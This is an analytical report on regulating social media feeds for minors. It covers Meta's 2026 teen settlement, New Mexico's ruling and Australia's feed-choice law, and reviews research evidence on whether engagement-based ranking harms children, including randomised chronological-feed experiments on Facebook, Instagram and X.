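Meta has agreed to all four in some form. On 26 August 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, in a federal court in California, entered a consent judgment, a court order whose terms the two sides negotiated. It ended a case in which states accused Meta of ensnaring young people and misleading the public about the risks. Meta denied the allegations. According to PPC Land, the documents cover 51 states and other jurisdictions, and most of the changes for teenagers are due by late February 2027.

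By default, a teenager will get two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook combined, resetting at midnight. The limit covers all accounts Meta can link to the same teenager. When time runs out, Meta may not suggest another of its apps, messaging or long videos as a way to carry on. Only a supervising parent can loosen the limit, for a day, a week, 30 days or until further notice.

Time spent on messages, settings or videos of at least 22 minutes does not count towards the allowance. A teenager who has used it up on short clips can therefore watch one 25-minute video after another. To prevent abuse, the exemption excludes compilations of shorter clips and videos padded with silence or a still image. But Meta now has a reason to steer teenagers towards longer videos, and the exemption does not stop it from choosing them with a personalised algorithm.

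Meta will also close the apps to teenagers from midnight to 6 a.m., except for messaging and settings, and turn off notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. From late December, it must pause the apps after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day and show a notice after any 15 minutes of continuous use. Autoplay will stay on unless the teenager turns it off or a parent requires it to be off.

The terms become stricter if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all come under equivalent rules, through a settlement, a law or auditor-certified voluntary compliance, and accept comparable age checks and audits. The daily limit would then fall to an hour per app, with two hours still the maximum across Meta's apps, and the night block would run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. A teenager who uses only Instagram would lose an hour a day, but one who splits two hours evenly between Instagram and Facebook would lose no daytime use.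 The first phase lasts five years. If the second phase begins, Meta's time limits continue for the full ten-year term.

These limits help the heaviest users most. A girl who spends 90 minutes a day on Instagram, all before midnight, will see a couple of interruptions and otherwise the same feed as before. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, points out that the settlement leaves infinite scroll untouched (quoted in Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). However, Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance, a youth advocacy group, expects the changes, including the option to turn off algorithmic feeds, to reduce compulsive use.

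New Mexico, which is not part of the settlement, won its own order on 6 August 2026. Chief Judge Bryan Biedscheid found that Meta's platforms had contributed to a teenage mental health crisis, and limited under-18s in the state to 90 hours a month on them. That averages three hours a day over a 30-day month, 50% more than the settlement allows. Because the limit is monthly, a teenager could also spend nine hours a day on the apps for ten days before reaching it. Meta has no deadline for introducing the limit and has said it will appeal (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*).

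The state had also asked the court to make Meta remove infinite scroll and autoplay. Biedscheid refused, and he ordered no change to algorithmic recommendations either. According to *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund* (Hendrix, 2026), he wrote that features used across the industry are a matter for legislators or the executive, and that changing them at one company risked "competitively damaging Meta's platforms to an unreasonable extent". He added that such an order might also conflict with the First Amendment and Section 230, because the features directly affect how content is presented.

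Concern about competition does not fully explain the decision, because the 90-hour limit also burdens Meta and none of its rivals. The legal risk explains more, since a time limit applies whatever a child is watching, whereas an order about recommendations would decide how other people's posts reach the screen. Neither reason is a strong objection to a state law. Legislators can bind every platform at once, and a day earlier Judge Davila had found the companies unlikely to win their First Amendment challenge to California's feed rules.

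Choosing between feed rules and time limits may be a mistake. Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics, told Huamani and Schuettler that the evidence for each design feature will look weaker when researchers test it alone, because the features affect children in combination. If she is right, replacing the ranking but keeping autoplay and infinite scroll could disappoint, and so could a time limit on an otherwise unchanged app.

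### Who makes the switch

The effect of a non-personalised feed depends heavily on how children get it, since it can be compulsory or a setting that hardly anyone finds.

| Arrangement | Where the child starts | Who can change it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ban | Non-personalised feed | Nobody | California's AB 1709, for under-16s |
| Parental consent | Non-personalised feed | A parent | New York's SAFE for Kids Act |
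| Protective default | Non-personalised feed | The user | What the Greens sought in Australia |
| Prompted option | The platform asks | The user | Australia's "My Feed, My Way"; Meta's settlement |
| Unprompted option | Personalised feed | A user who finds the setting | Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act |

Defaults matter because most people leave settings alone. Suppose that 10 in every 100 teenagers ever change their feed, whatever the default. Then 10 would end up with a non-personalised feed if the personalised one were the default and nothing prompted them to switch, compared with 90 if the non-personalised feed were the default.

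Published evidence on how many people choose these feeds is poor. Moehring and colleagues report that optional feeds, including those that platforms built to comply with Article 38, "see little uptake", and attribute this to settings that are hard to find and understand. They give no percentage, so "little" could mean 1% or 10%. People may also know about the option but find the feed dull. A well-designed prompt would help to separate these explanations, because everyone would have seen the choice.

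Australia plans to use such a prompt. Under an initiative the government announced in September (Prime Minister of Australia, *My feed, My Way*), platforms must notify new and existing users and let them choose a default feed of either personalised recommendations or posts from the friends and creators they follow. Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November (Smalley, 2026, *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*). The vote created the legal framework, and a 12-month transition follows, according to GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026).

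According to the law firm Mallesons' *Digital duty of care*, the September draft did not directly mention the feed choice, and the government would apparently introduce it through the communications minister's power to require "user empowerment tools". The details may therefore depend on the minister. Pandey (2026), in *Don't Want Algorithms Picking Your Feed?*, reports that the choice is for users above 16, since Australia already keeps younger children off social media. Among minors, it therefore affects only the oldest.

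The government calls the prompt a "neutral choice", according to Secomb, in *Anika Wells' social media algorithm laws questioned*. The Nightly's *Social media laws* reports that the Greens and safety campaigners had wanted a non-algorithmic default that users would have to switch off. Most experts also preferred that approach, according to Pearlman (2026), in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*. How neutral the prompt is will depend on what happens to people who ignore it. It is a real choice if the app stays closed until they answer, but in effect an opt-out if they keep their personalised feed.

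Meta's settlement sets more specific rules for the prompt. Meta must clearly offer the teenager the non-personalised feed within 10 days of identifying a new teenage account, and every 90 days after that. It may not preselect or favour either answer, and must keep the question separate from other settings. The teenager can turn the reminders off, and a supervising parent can impose the non-personalised feed. The option is due in late December 2026, so there is no data yet on how many teenagers will accept it.

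Under the same settlement, however, the two-hour limit applies unless a parent lifts it. A teenager whose parents never look at the settings will therefore have a strict time limit and, unless the teenager chooses otherwise, a personalised feed. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group, told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement relies too much on parental controls and leaves in place default algorithms that keep children on the apps. Her criticism applies more to the feed than to the time limit, which protects children whether or not their parents pay attention.

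Requiring parental consent for a personalised feed, as New York does, also protects the children of inattentive parents, at least at first. But consent could become a formality, with a child who wants the personalised feed handing over a phone and a busy parent tapping "agree". Companies have an interest in making that easy, and little reason to improve the non-personalised feed if a dull one leads more children to ask for permission. They have the same incentive with any option or default that the user can change.

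A flat ban removes that incentive. If no one can switch personalisation back on, a platform that wants to keep its fourteen-year-old users has to make the non-personalised feed good. But the ban also rules out a personalised feed that serves children better, so platforms would have no reason to develop one for them.

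## The argument that ranking harms children

The laws that restrict feeds rest on a claim about cause and effect. When California defended SB 976 in the California Department of Justice's *Answering Brief* (2025), its lawyers argued that platforms design features to hold attention, that these features lead children to use the apps compulsively, and that compulsive use damages their mental health and sleep. Applied to ranking, the argument has four premises:

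1. Engagement-based ranking makes minors use the apps more.
2. Minors would rather not have part of that extra use.
3. The extra use harms their well-being, sleep or attention.
4. Removing the ranking would remove the harm.

The argument can rest on either unwanted use or harm to health. An hour that a teenager regrets is a loss even if it doesn't affect their score on a depression questionnaire, and an hour they enjoy can still harm their health if it replaces sleep. In both cases the argument needs the fourth premise, because a ban on ranking would achieve little if the harm continued in an unranked feed.

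### 1. Ranking makes minors use the apps more

Platforms test versions of the feed on random groups of users and tend to keep the ones people spend more time on, so a feed built this way very likely increases use. Wall Street Journal reporters ran more than 100 automated TikTok accounts in 2021 and found that watch time was central to what TikTok showed the accounts next, according to *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025).

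A platform's own tests usually compare one ranked feed with another, so they do not show how long a child would stay without personalised ranking. Experiments that replaced the ranked feed test this more directly. Trends over time are a poor test. According to California's brief, almost half of American adolescents say they are online "almost constantly", about twice the share in 2015. But short videos and the pandemic also changed how teenagers spent their time over those years.

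Even a firm finding that ranking adds twenty minutes a day to children's viewing would not show why they watch longer. The videos might be better, or just harder to stop watching.

### 2. Part of the extra use is unwanted

Session length alone cannot distinguish between those two explanations. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan show why with a mathematical model of a platform that wants its users to be happy but can observe only how long they stay.

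Each user in the model has a thoughtful self and an impulsive self. Four quantities determine how a session goes:

- *v* is the average value of a post to the thoughtful self.
- *W* is the value of spending the same time on something else.
- *q* is the chance, after each post, that the thoughtful self still wants more. Once it has had enough, further posts are worth nothing to it.
- *p* is the chance, after each post, that the impulsive self moves on to the next one before the thoughtful self can decide to stop. The researchers call this "moreishness".

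A session therefore has a wanted part, averaging 1/(1 − q) posts, and an overrun, averaging p/(1 − p) posts. The user gains v − W on each wanted post and loses W on each post in the overrun:

**length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)**

**net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)**

If the net value would be negative, the user stays away and the length is zero.

Take an invented girl who watches short videos, with W = 1 and v = 1.5.

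| Feed | q | p | Wanted videos | Overrun | Session length | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Interest lasts longer | 0.933 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Moreish | 0.90 | 0.80 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.833 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |

The platform sees a fifteen-video session in both the second row and the last, but the girl is 50% better off than at the start in the second row and gets nothing from the visit in the last. If the platform then makes the feed any more moreish, she quits, and her session length drops from fifteen to zero without warning. The researchers prove that whenever moreishness is the only thing the platform can change, the setting that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with no benefit.

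Moreish videos are not always bad for her. If they are also more enjoyable, so that v rises by 0.4 times p, then at p = 0.5 her session lasts 11 videos and is worth 6 to her, more than at the start. But if the platform keeps raising p until sessions are as long as possible, they reach about 19 videos and are again worth nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues compare some content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling, and other content to crisps.

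Real platforms have more to go on than session length, including survey answers and "not interested" taps. The model also assumes that users correctly foresee the overrun and stay away when a visit is not worth it. But in an earlier experiment, *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) found that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems and inattentive to how habits build up. A real teenager could therefore keep returning to a feed that leaves her worse off.

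The same three economists set out what the experiment implies for policy in *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026). Psychiatry's main diagnostic manual does not list social media addiction as a disorder, so they use an economic definition, in which use today increases use tomorrow and people fail to cut down when they mean to. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults and tracked their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones.

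The researchers offered one randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, this group still spent 12 minutes a day less on the apps than the control group, which is evidence that the apps are habit-forming. Another group received an optional tool for setting daily limits on each app. In this group, 89% used the tool, and use of the apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which suggests that they had trouble limiting their use on their own.

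From these results the economists estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, accounted for 48 minutes, or 31%, of daily use on average. The estimate was under 10 minutes for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%.

The participants were 34 years old on average and none were minors, though the main effects were similar among those under 30. The experiment also took place before short videos spread across the main platforms. The researchers helped participants set their limits, which probably made the limits work better. Most importantly for feed laws, the 48 minutes cover every activity people struggled to stop, including web browsing and Snapchat chats, so ranking accounts for only some of that time.

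*'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020) connects unwanted use more closely to the feed. It reports that most people who want to use Facebook less do not want to give it up. They want, for example, to scroll the news feed less while still posting in a university group. California's brief cites a nationally representative survey in which more than a third of girls aged 11 to 15 described their social media use as an addiction. These are self-reports cited by one side in a lawsuit, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that young people are simply getting what they want.

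Weak self-control explains why people stay too long on an app, but not why they would open one they wish did not exist. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation based on what everyone else is doing. They asked more than 1,000 American college students, all 18 or over, how much they would want to be paid to give up an app for four weeks, and carried out some of the offers so that students had a reason to answer honestly.

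Users wanted an average of $55 to leave TikTok while their fellow students stayed on it, and $47 to leave Instagram. If everyone taking part at their university would leave at once, users would instead pay an average of $24 to have TikTok switched off and $6 for Instagram. Students who did not use the apps would pay more than that. The researchers call this a product market trap, in which people use something because others do, although they would prefer that nobody had it.

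The number of students who are trapped is uncertain. Among TikTok users, 60% made choices implying that they would be better off without the platform on campus, but only 33% said in a survey that they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram, the figures were 46% and 57%.

The trap also gives only partial support to a ban on ranking. Among users who stayed on an app they wanted gone, 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason. A fifteen-year-old with an unranked Instagram feed would still fear missing her friends' posts. But the trap is a reason to prefer rules that cover all children over options that each child must choose alone. A boy who is the only one in his class to switch off the personalised feed misses the videos everyone else is talking about, but he would miss much less if the whole class lost it.

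### 3. The extra use harms well-being, sleep or attention

The argument's most striking numbers come from *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health* (Xiao, Meng and colleagues, 2025), published in the medical journal JAMA. The researchers used four years of data on 4,285 American children, who were 10 years old on average at the start. In the last three yearly surveys, the children answered questions about compulsive use of social media, phones and video games, and the researchers grouped them by how their answers changed. Nearly a third showed increasingly addictive use of social media or phones from age 11.

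Children whose addictive use of social media was increasing had 2.14 times the risk of suicidal behaviour of those whose addictive use stayed low (95% confidence interval 1.61 to 2.85). Children with the highest levels of addictive use had 2.39 times the risk (1.66 to 3.43). If 4 in 100 children in the low group had shown suicidal behaviour, between 8 and 9 in 100 in the increasing group would have. Differences in everyday behaviour were much smaller. The increasing group scored 1.05 points higher for problems such as aggression, on a scale with a standard deviation of 10.

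Total screen time at the start of the study did not predict any of these outcomes. Chris Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, concluded in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at addictive screen use* that "time spent on screens does not predict mental health". That conclusion is too broad, because the study measured total screen time when the children were about ten. *Prospective Predictors of Adolescent Screen Time and Problematic Screen Use* (Grund and Luciana, 2025), which uses the same national cohort, describes screen use at that age as minimal. The result is therefore little evidence about a thirteen-year-old who spends four hours a day on TikTok. Jason Nagata, who also studies children's screen time, found a link between more screen time at age nine and suicidal behaviour two years later. He argues in The Star's *Real risk to youth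 mental health is 'addictive use', not screen time* (2025) that time still matters because it crowds out sleep, exercise and meeting friends.

None of these results shows that social media caused the harm. Unhappy children may turn to their phones for comfort, which may then make them unhappier. The York psychologist Lisa Henderson pointed out that the JAMA study did not test for this spiral. A third factor could also cause both the phone use and the harm. Grund and Luciana followed 4,754 children from the cohort and found that those with higher "urgency", a form of impulsivity, at nine or ten had more screen time at 12 to 15. An impulsive child might be more likely both to scroll late into the night and to attempt self-harm, even if scrolling had no effect.

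The measure of addictive use is another difficulty. According to Amy Orben, who studies technology and mental health at Cambridge, it covers children who use technology to avoid their problems or feel that it is harming their schoolwork. A child can therefore score highly just because they already had problems.

A broader review, *Digital Media Use and Child Health and Development* (Teague, Somoray and colleagues, 2026), gives a better idea of the typical size of the link. It combined 153 studies that followed children over time. Children who used more social media tended to have more symptoms of depression, with a correlation of 0.09 (0.06 to 0.12). The correlation was 0.11 for self-injury, 0.14 for substance use and 0.21 for later problematic internet use.

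A correlation of 0.09 is small. If children were split evenly into heavier and lighter users, about 53 in 100 of the heavier users would have above-average symptoms, compared with 47 in 100 of the lighter users. Only about 21% of the results were adjusted for how the children were doing at the start, so most could not separate the effect of social media from existing unhappiness. The link with depression was also much weaker in studies lasting more than a year than in shorter ones. If harm from social media built up over the years, the longer studies should have found a stronger link.

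Ferguson thinks even this overstates the case. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to systematic review and meta-analysis*, he says the results would explain barely 1% of the differences in children's mental health, and that flaws in the underlying studies could account for that much. He sees heavy screen use mainly as a sign of trouble at school or at home. Pete Etchells, another psychologist, says in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a cohort study looking at screen use* that links between screens and poor outcomes often shrink or disappear once researchers account for other factors.

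There are good replies to the first point. Teague and colleagues note that the effects are about as large as those of physical inactivity and poor diet, which governments try to change, although that comparison assumes the link is causal. The effect could also be small on average but larger for some children. *Adolescent screen time, anxiety/depression, and alcohol/e-cigarette use*, a study of the same American cohort, found a link between social media and depression that was strongest among heavy users, but no link with anxiety. And if Bursztyn and colleagues are right that one person's use makes others worse off, comparing heavy and light users in the same school misses any harm they share.

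The sceptics' point about causes is harder to answer without experiments. Orben's position seems the most reasonable on present evidence. She says the review strengthens but does not prove the claim that social media may cause harm. She supports acting to protect children in the meantime.

In a randomised trial, chance decides who cuts down on social media, so existing unhappiness cannot explain the results. Adults whom Allcott and colleagues paid to use social media less gained 0.09 SD in overall well-being. Those given a tool to limit their own use gained 0.04 SD, too little to distinguish from zero. When the same research group paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks, the gain was also 0.09 SD, and in a later study of leaving Facebook or Instagram it was about 0.05 SD. Psychological treatments such as self-help courses produce gains two and a half to four times as large as 0.09 SD.

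California says in its brief that limiting habit-forming features decreases depression and anxiety. It may be relying on other trials, because neither change was significant in this trial. The gain came mainly from better concentration and less distraction. Participants also reported fewer of the habits associated with addiction, such as losing sleep because of their phones.

The trial evidence on children is much more limited. One trial in which families cut children's screen use found that some mental health symptoms had decreased after two weeks. Ben Carter, a medical statistician at King's College London, noted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to secondary analysis of an RCT on screen media use* that some analyses may have had too few participants and that the trial counted television as screen time. The trial therefore provides little evidence about social media in particular.

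A larger trial is under way in Bradford, in northern England. According to its registration, ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial* (2026), researchers including Orben will recruit pupils aged 12 to 15 at 10 to 12 schools. For six weeks, an app will limit half of the year groups to an hour of social media a day and block it from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m. The main outcome is anxiety. Because whole year groups will cut down together, pupils should feel less fear of missing out than if they cut down alone. Lightfoot and Lewer (2026), in *Adolescent perspectives on potential social media restrictions for under 16s*, expect results in spring or summer 2027, after New York's and California's new rules take effect. The trial will test a time limit and a curfew, so even a clear benefit would not show that ranking causes harm.

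The evidence on attention is weaker still. Adults who cut down reported concentrating better, but this was their own impression. Among children, Teague and colleagues found that heavier social media users did slightly worse at school (a correlation of −0.07), but the link was no longer statistically significant when they excluded the lowest-quality studies. Children who played more video games had slightly better attention and self-control. None of this research tested whether a ranked feed of short videos weakens a teenager's attention.

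### 4. Removing the ranking would remove the harm

Ranking contributes more to some of social media's harms to children than to others. The case against it is clearest for harmful content, because a recommender system can choose worse posts without increasing the time a child spends online. In Scimex's *Meta changes for protecting younger users* (2026), Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies recommender systems at the University of Technology Sydney, says that a new account that looks like it belongs to a teenage boy starts receiving toxic-masculinity videos within about half an hour. He explains that the boys aren't looking for these videos, but new accounts are shown what similar users watch. In *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025), Eltaher and colleagues audited TikTok, YouTube and Instagram and found that accounts registered as 13-year-olds encountered harmful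 content more often and sooner than accounts of older users.

A feed of followed accounts would protect that boy unless he chose to follow the people making the videos. A popularity feed would protect him only if the videos did not become popular or moderators removed them, but pausing over one would no longer cause the platform to show him more.

**Social comparison.** Lewis Mitchell, a data scientist at Adelaide University, told Scimex that comparing oneself with others on platforms like Instagram has negative effects, particularly on body image. Ranking may worsen this by favouring the most striking photographs, but a chronological feed would still show a girl her classmates' holidays and the influencers she follows. Like counts and appearance filters probably matter as much as ranking, and Meta's settlement restricts both for teenagers.

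Private messages do not depend on ranking. A child whose classmates bully her in a group chat would get the same messages under any of the new feed rules. Teague and colleagues found a correlation of 0.05 between messaging and depression, a little over half the correlation for social media. Some of the link with social media may therefore come from being in constant contact with other people, though the messaging estimate is imprecise and could be close to zero.

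**Notifications bring people back to an app whatever the feed contains.** *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use* (2019) found that Facebook users who reported problematic use received 27.4% more notifications than others and responded to a larger share of them. The difference was small (0.15 SD), and heavier use may cause the extra notifications, since people who post and comment more get more replies. New York's overnight limit on notifications may improve sleep more than its rule on feeds.

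Autoplay and infinite scroll make it harder to stop using a feed. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, they do less harm in a feed of friends' posts than in one chosen to make users want more. Removing the ranking could therefore reduce the harm from these features, but would not eliminate it.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that opposes AB 1709, says that "addictive design" is "a platitude that doesn't target specific harms to children online" (ITIF, 2026). The criticism is partly fair, because a law against ranking does not address bullying or comparison with friends. It is weaker for harms that recommender systems do cause, because nobody can list in advance every kind of video that might hurt a particular child.

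A partial restriction may also bring less than a proportionate benefit. J. John Mann, a psychiatrist who co-wrote the JAMA study, told Columbia University Irving Medical Center that researchers do not know whether compulsive users need to lose access altogether or only have it restricted. In treating addiction, he said, partial access "can quickly reinforce the addiction". A teenager who loses one app's personalised feed can also move to another app that still has one. However, the habit effect that Allcott and colleagues measured suggests that if a duller feed reduces use, part of the reduction should last.

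Their results also allow a rough guess at the benefit. Adults who cut their use by 56 minutes a day gained 0.09 SD in well-being, and those who cut it by 22 minutes gained 0.04. If losing the ranked feed cut a teenager's use by 20 minutes, the same ratio would give a gain of about 0.03 SD, which only a very large study could detect. This assumes that teenagers respond as adults do and that ranking harms them only by increasing their use. The gain could be much larger for the minority who lose more than 100 minutes a day to poor self-control, or for a girl whose feed is full of extreme diets.

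## What happened when ranking was switched off

Researchers can test guesses about lost screen time by moving randomly chosen people off a ranked feed and comparing them with people who stay on it. Facebook, academics working with Meta, and an independent team studying X have all done this. Each used a chronological feed or something close to it as the replacement, and the published results come almost entirely from adults.

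| Test | Who took part | Length | Change in use | Change in well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 (internal) | 0.05% of users | About a week | Engagement fell "significantly" | Not reported |
| Facebook, 2020 | US adults | Three months | 21% less time | Not a main outcome |
| Instagram, 2020 | US adults | Three months | 11% less time | Not a main outcome |
| X, 2023: ranked to chronological | 3,759 adults who began on the ranked feed | Seven weeks | Engagement down 0.06 SD, not clearly different from zero | None detected |
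| X, 2023: chronological to ranked | 1,206 adults who began on the chronological feed | Seven weeks | Engagement up 0.14 SD | None detected |
| Instagram, figures its head gave in 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Engagement down by up to 50% | Not disclosed |

### Facebook's internal test

In February 2018 a Facebook researcher almost entirely turned off ranking for 0.05% of users, according to Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021). Facebook then had more than two billion monthly users, so the test covered about a million people. The results became public in October 2021, when Kantrowitz's *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment* (2021) reported on documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had leaked.

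Birchtree's blog post *Facebook Switched to a Reverse-Chronological Timeline* quotes the main findings. Engagement dropped, people hid 50% more posts, posts from Facebook Groups rose to the top, and Facebook earned more from people scrolling. The increase in hidden posts is the closest of these findings to a measure of satisfaction, and it suggests that people liked their feeds less. Group posts probably rose because a busy group posts far more in a day than a friend does.

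The blogger concluded that users also spent more time on Facebook, but seeing more advertisements doesn't show this, because someone who scrolls quickly past dull posts sees more of them per minute without staying longer. The test lasted only a week, which gave people little time to leave noisy groups or follow different accounts, so it is weak evidence about a permanent change.

### The 2020 election experiment

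The best-known test ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, around the US presidential election. Andrew Guess of Princeton and colleagues, some of them Meta employees, randomly assigned consenting adult users of Facebook and Instagram to either a chronological feed or the usual ranked one. More than 20,000 people took part on each app. According to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the academics had the final say over what they published.

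The participants were heavy users. Those who kept Facebook's ranked feed spent 73% more time on it each day than the average American user, while those on the chronological feed spent 37% more, a drop of about 21%. On Instagram the drop was about 11%. For someone who would otherwise spend an hour a day on the app, that is about 12 minutes less on Facebook and 7 minutes less on Instagram. A teenager would have to spend three hours a day on Instagram for an 11% drop to equal 20 minutes.

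The chronological feed on Facebook contained 15% more political content. Content from untrustworthy sources rose by 69%, from 2.6% of the feed to about 4.4%, while uncivil posts fell by 43%, from 3.2% to about 1.8%. The changes on Instagram were smaller. Untrustworthy content rose by 22% from a lower starting point, and incivility did not fall. For children, the drop in uncivil posts on Facebook may matter more than the rise in untrustworthy content.

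Switching off ranking did not change participants' political attitudes over three months. The researchers were studying an election and mainly measured political outcomes, so the experiment provides little evidence about mood or sleep.

Guess and colleagues also found that Instagram users who were switched to a chronological feed spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, so some of the time Instagram lost went to apps that still ranked their feeds. If a law covered every large platform, teenagers would have less reason to leave Instagram for a rival. Instagram might then lose less time than it did in the experiment, but total time in personalised feeds would fall much further.

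The content results have a serious flaw because Meta changed the comparison feed partway through the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranked feed around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes.

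Using a separate set of Meta's data, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% in the ranked feed over a period that overlapped with the experiment. Guess and colleagues had found 41% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% fall and did not affect the chronological feed, the gap without them would have been about 22%, roughly half as large. This estimate is rough because the two teams measured untrustworthy content differently and the dates do not match exactly.

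*Science* published the critique with an editorial and a response from the original researchers, according to Courthouse News. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the journal's editor that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the research team had not discussed them much.

The critique matters less for the finding about time spent. Emergency changes that demoted unreliable news could have made the ranked feed slightly more or less absorbing, but they are unlikely to explain a 21% difference.

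### X in 2023

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) is an independent study that avoided Meta's involvement by using a choice X already offered its users, between the ranked "For you" feed and the chronological "Following" feed. The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it. The 4,965 people who finished the study were about 50 years old on average. About 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed most or all of the time.

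Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one, so it could test switching in both directions. Engagement rose by 0.14 SD (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.25) among people who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one. It fell by 0.06 SD among those who moved the other way, a change that could be due to chance. The two intervals overlap once the sign of one is reversed, so the effects may be closer in size than they look. The researchers had no access to X's records and relied on participants' own reports of their use.

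Neither switch had a detectable effect on life satisfaction. For people who left the ranked feed, the estimated effect was close to zero, with a margin of error of about ±0.04 SD, calculated from the reported figures. A large gain is therefore unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a gain of 0.03 SD, the rough guess for teenagers in the previous section. Participants' use also barely changed, so there was little reason to expect them to feel better.

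The two feeds showed very different posts. Those in the ranked feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. News organisations supplied 11% of posts in the ranked feed and 27% in the chronological feed, while entertainment accounts supplied 52% of the ranked feed and 42% of the chronological one.

*Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) describes another randomised test on X, in which software restricted each participant's home page to one timeline and later switched them to the other. The ranked timeline contained less news, but of higher quality. Participants' overall opinion of X hardly changed.

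Gauthier and colleagues also found that the ranked feed had a lasting effect on whom people followed. Users who moved to it began following more conservative activists. By the end of the study, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. Users who left the ranked feed did not change the kinds of accounts they followed.

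This suggests that the timing of a restriction matters for children. A fifteen-year-old who has spent three years on a ranked feed will have followed accounts that it recommended, and a chronological feed will keep showing posts from those accounts. A child who opens a first account after the rules take effect will start with a follow list that ranking has not influenced.

### Choosing a chronological feed and being assigned one

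The X users who had already picked the chronological feed were slightly older than the rest, and more likely to be white (82% against 77%) and to have a college education (63% against 56%). They also used X more often, and more of them used it for serious news (73% against 68%).

When the researchers randomly moved some users from the chronological feed to the ranked one, those users' engagement went up. Simply comparing people on the two feeds would suggest that a chronological feed makes people use X more, because the people who had sought it out were already keen users.

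Gauthier and colleagues suggest that users who want more control might both choose the chronological feed and respond unusually to a ranked one. They adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but could not rule out differences in personality.

The same problem affects any figures that platforms publish about an optional feed. Teenagers who turn off personalisation might be happier a year later because confident teenagers with attentive parents are more likely to turn it off, or unhappier because those already struggling with their phones sought out the setting.

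### What users said about individual posts

Time spent cannot show whether people want what a feed gives them, so Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked users in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter, collected the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed and the ten newest from accounts that person followed, and asked about each tweet in mixed order. Nobody changed feeds, so the study compares the feeds' contents and does not measure the effects of switching.

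The ranked tweets expressed more anger (0.47 SD), more sadness and anxiety (a little over 0.2 SD each) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24 SD). Participants felt worse about their political opponents after reading them, and did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm had picked. Readers reported feeling happier with the ranked tweets, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected happiness to rise and the other three emotions to fall.

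The team then built a third feed from the tweets each person most wanted to see more of. It contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more posts that agreed with the person's views. This supports the idea that ranking by what users ask for can reduce some of the effects of ranking by engagement, though it may also narrow the feed. It is less clear how far this applies to a fourteen-year-old's videos of football and make-up, which rarely involve opposing sides.

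### Instagram's 50% figure

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, gave the largest figure at a briefing for Australian journalists on 10 September 2026, while the government was consulting on its plan to make platforms offer a feed without recommendations. He said that without the ranking system, engagement can fall by as much as 50% and satisfaction scores drop sharply (The Next Web, *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). He also called a chronological feed "much worse" (Schoon, 2026, *Instagram chief thinks a chronological feed is 'much worse'*) and argued that creators would find it harder to reach an audience (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram Chief warns against eliminating algorithms*).

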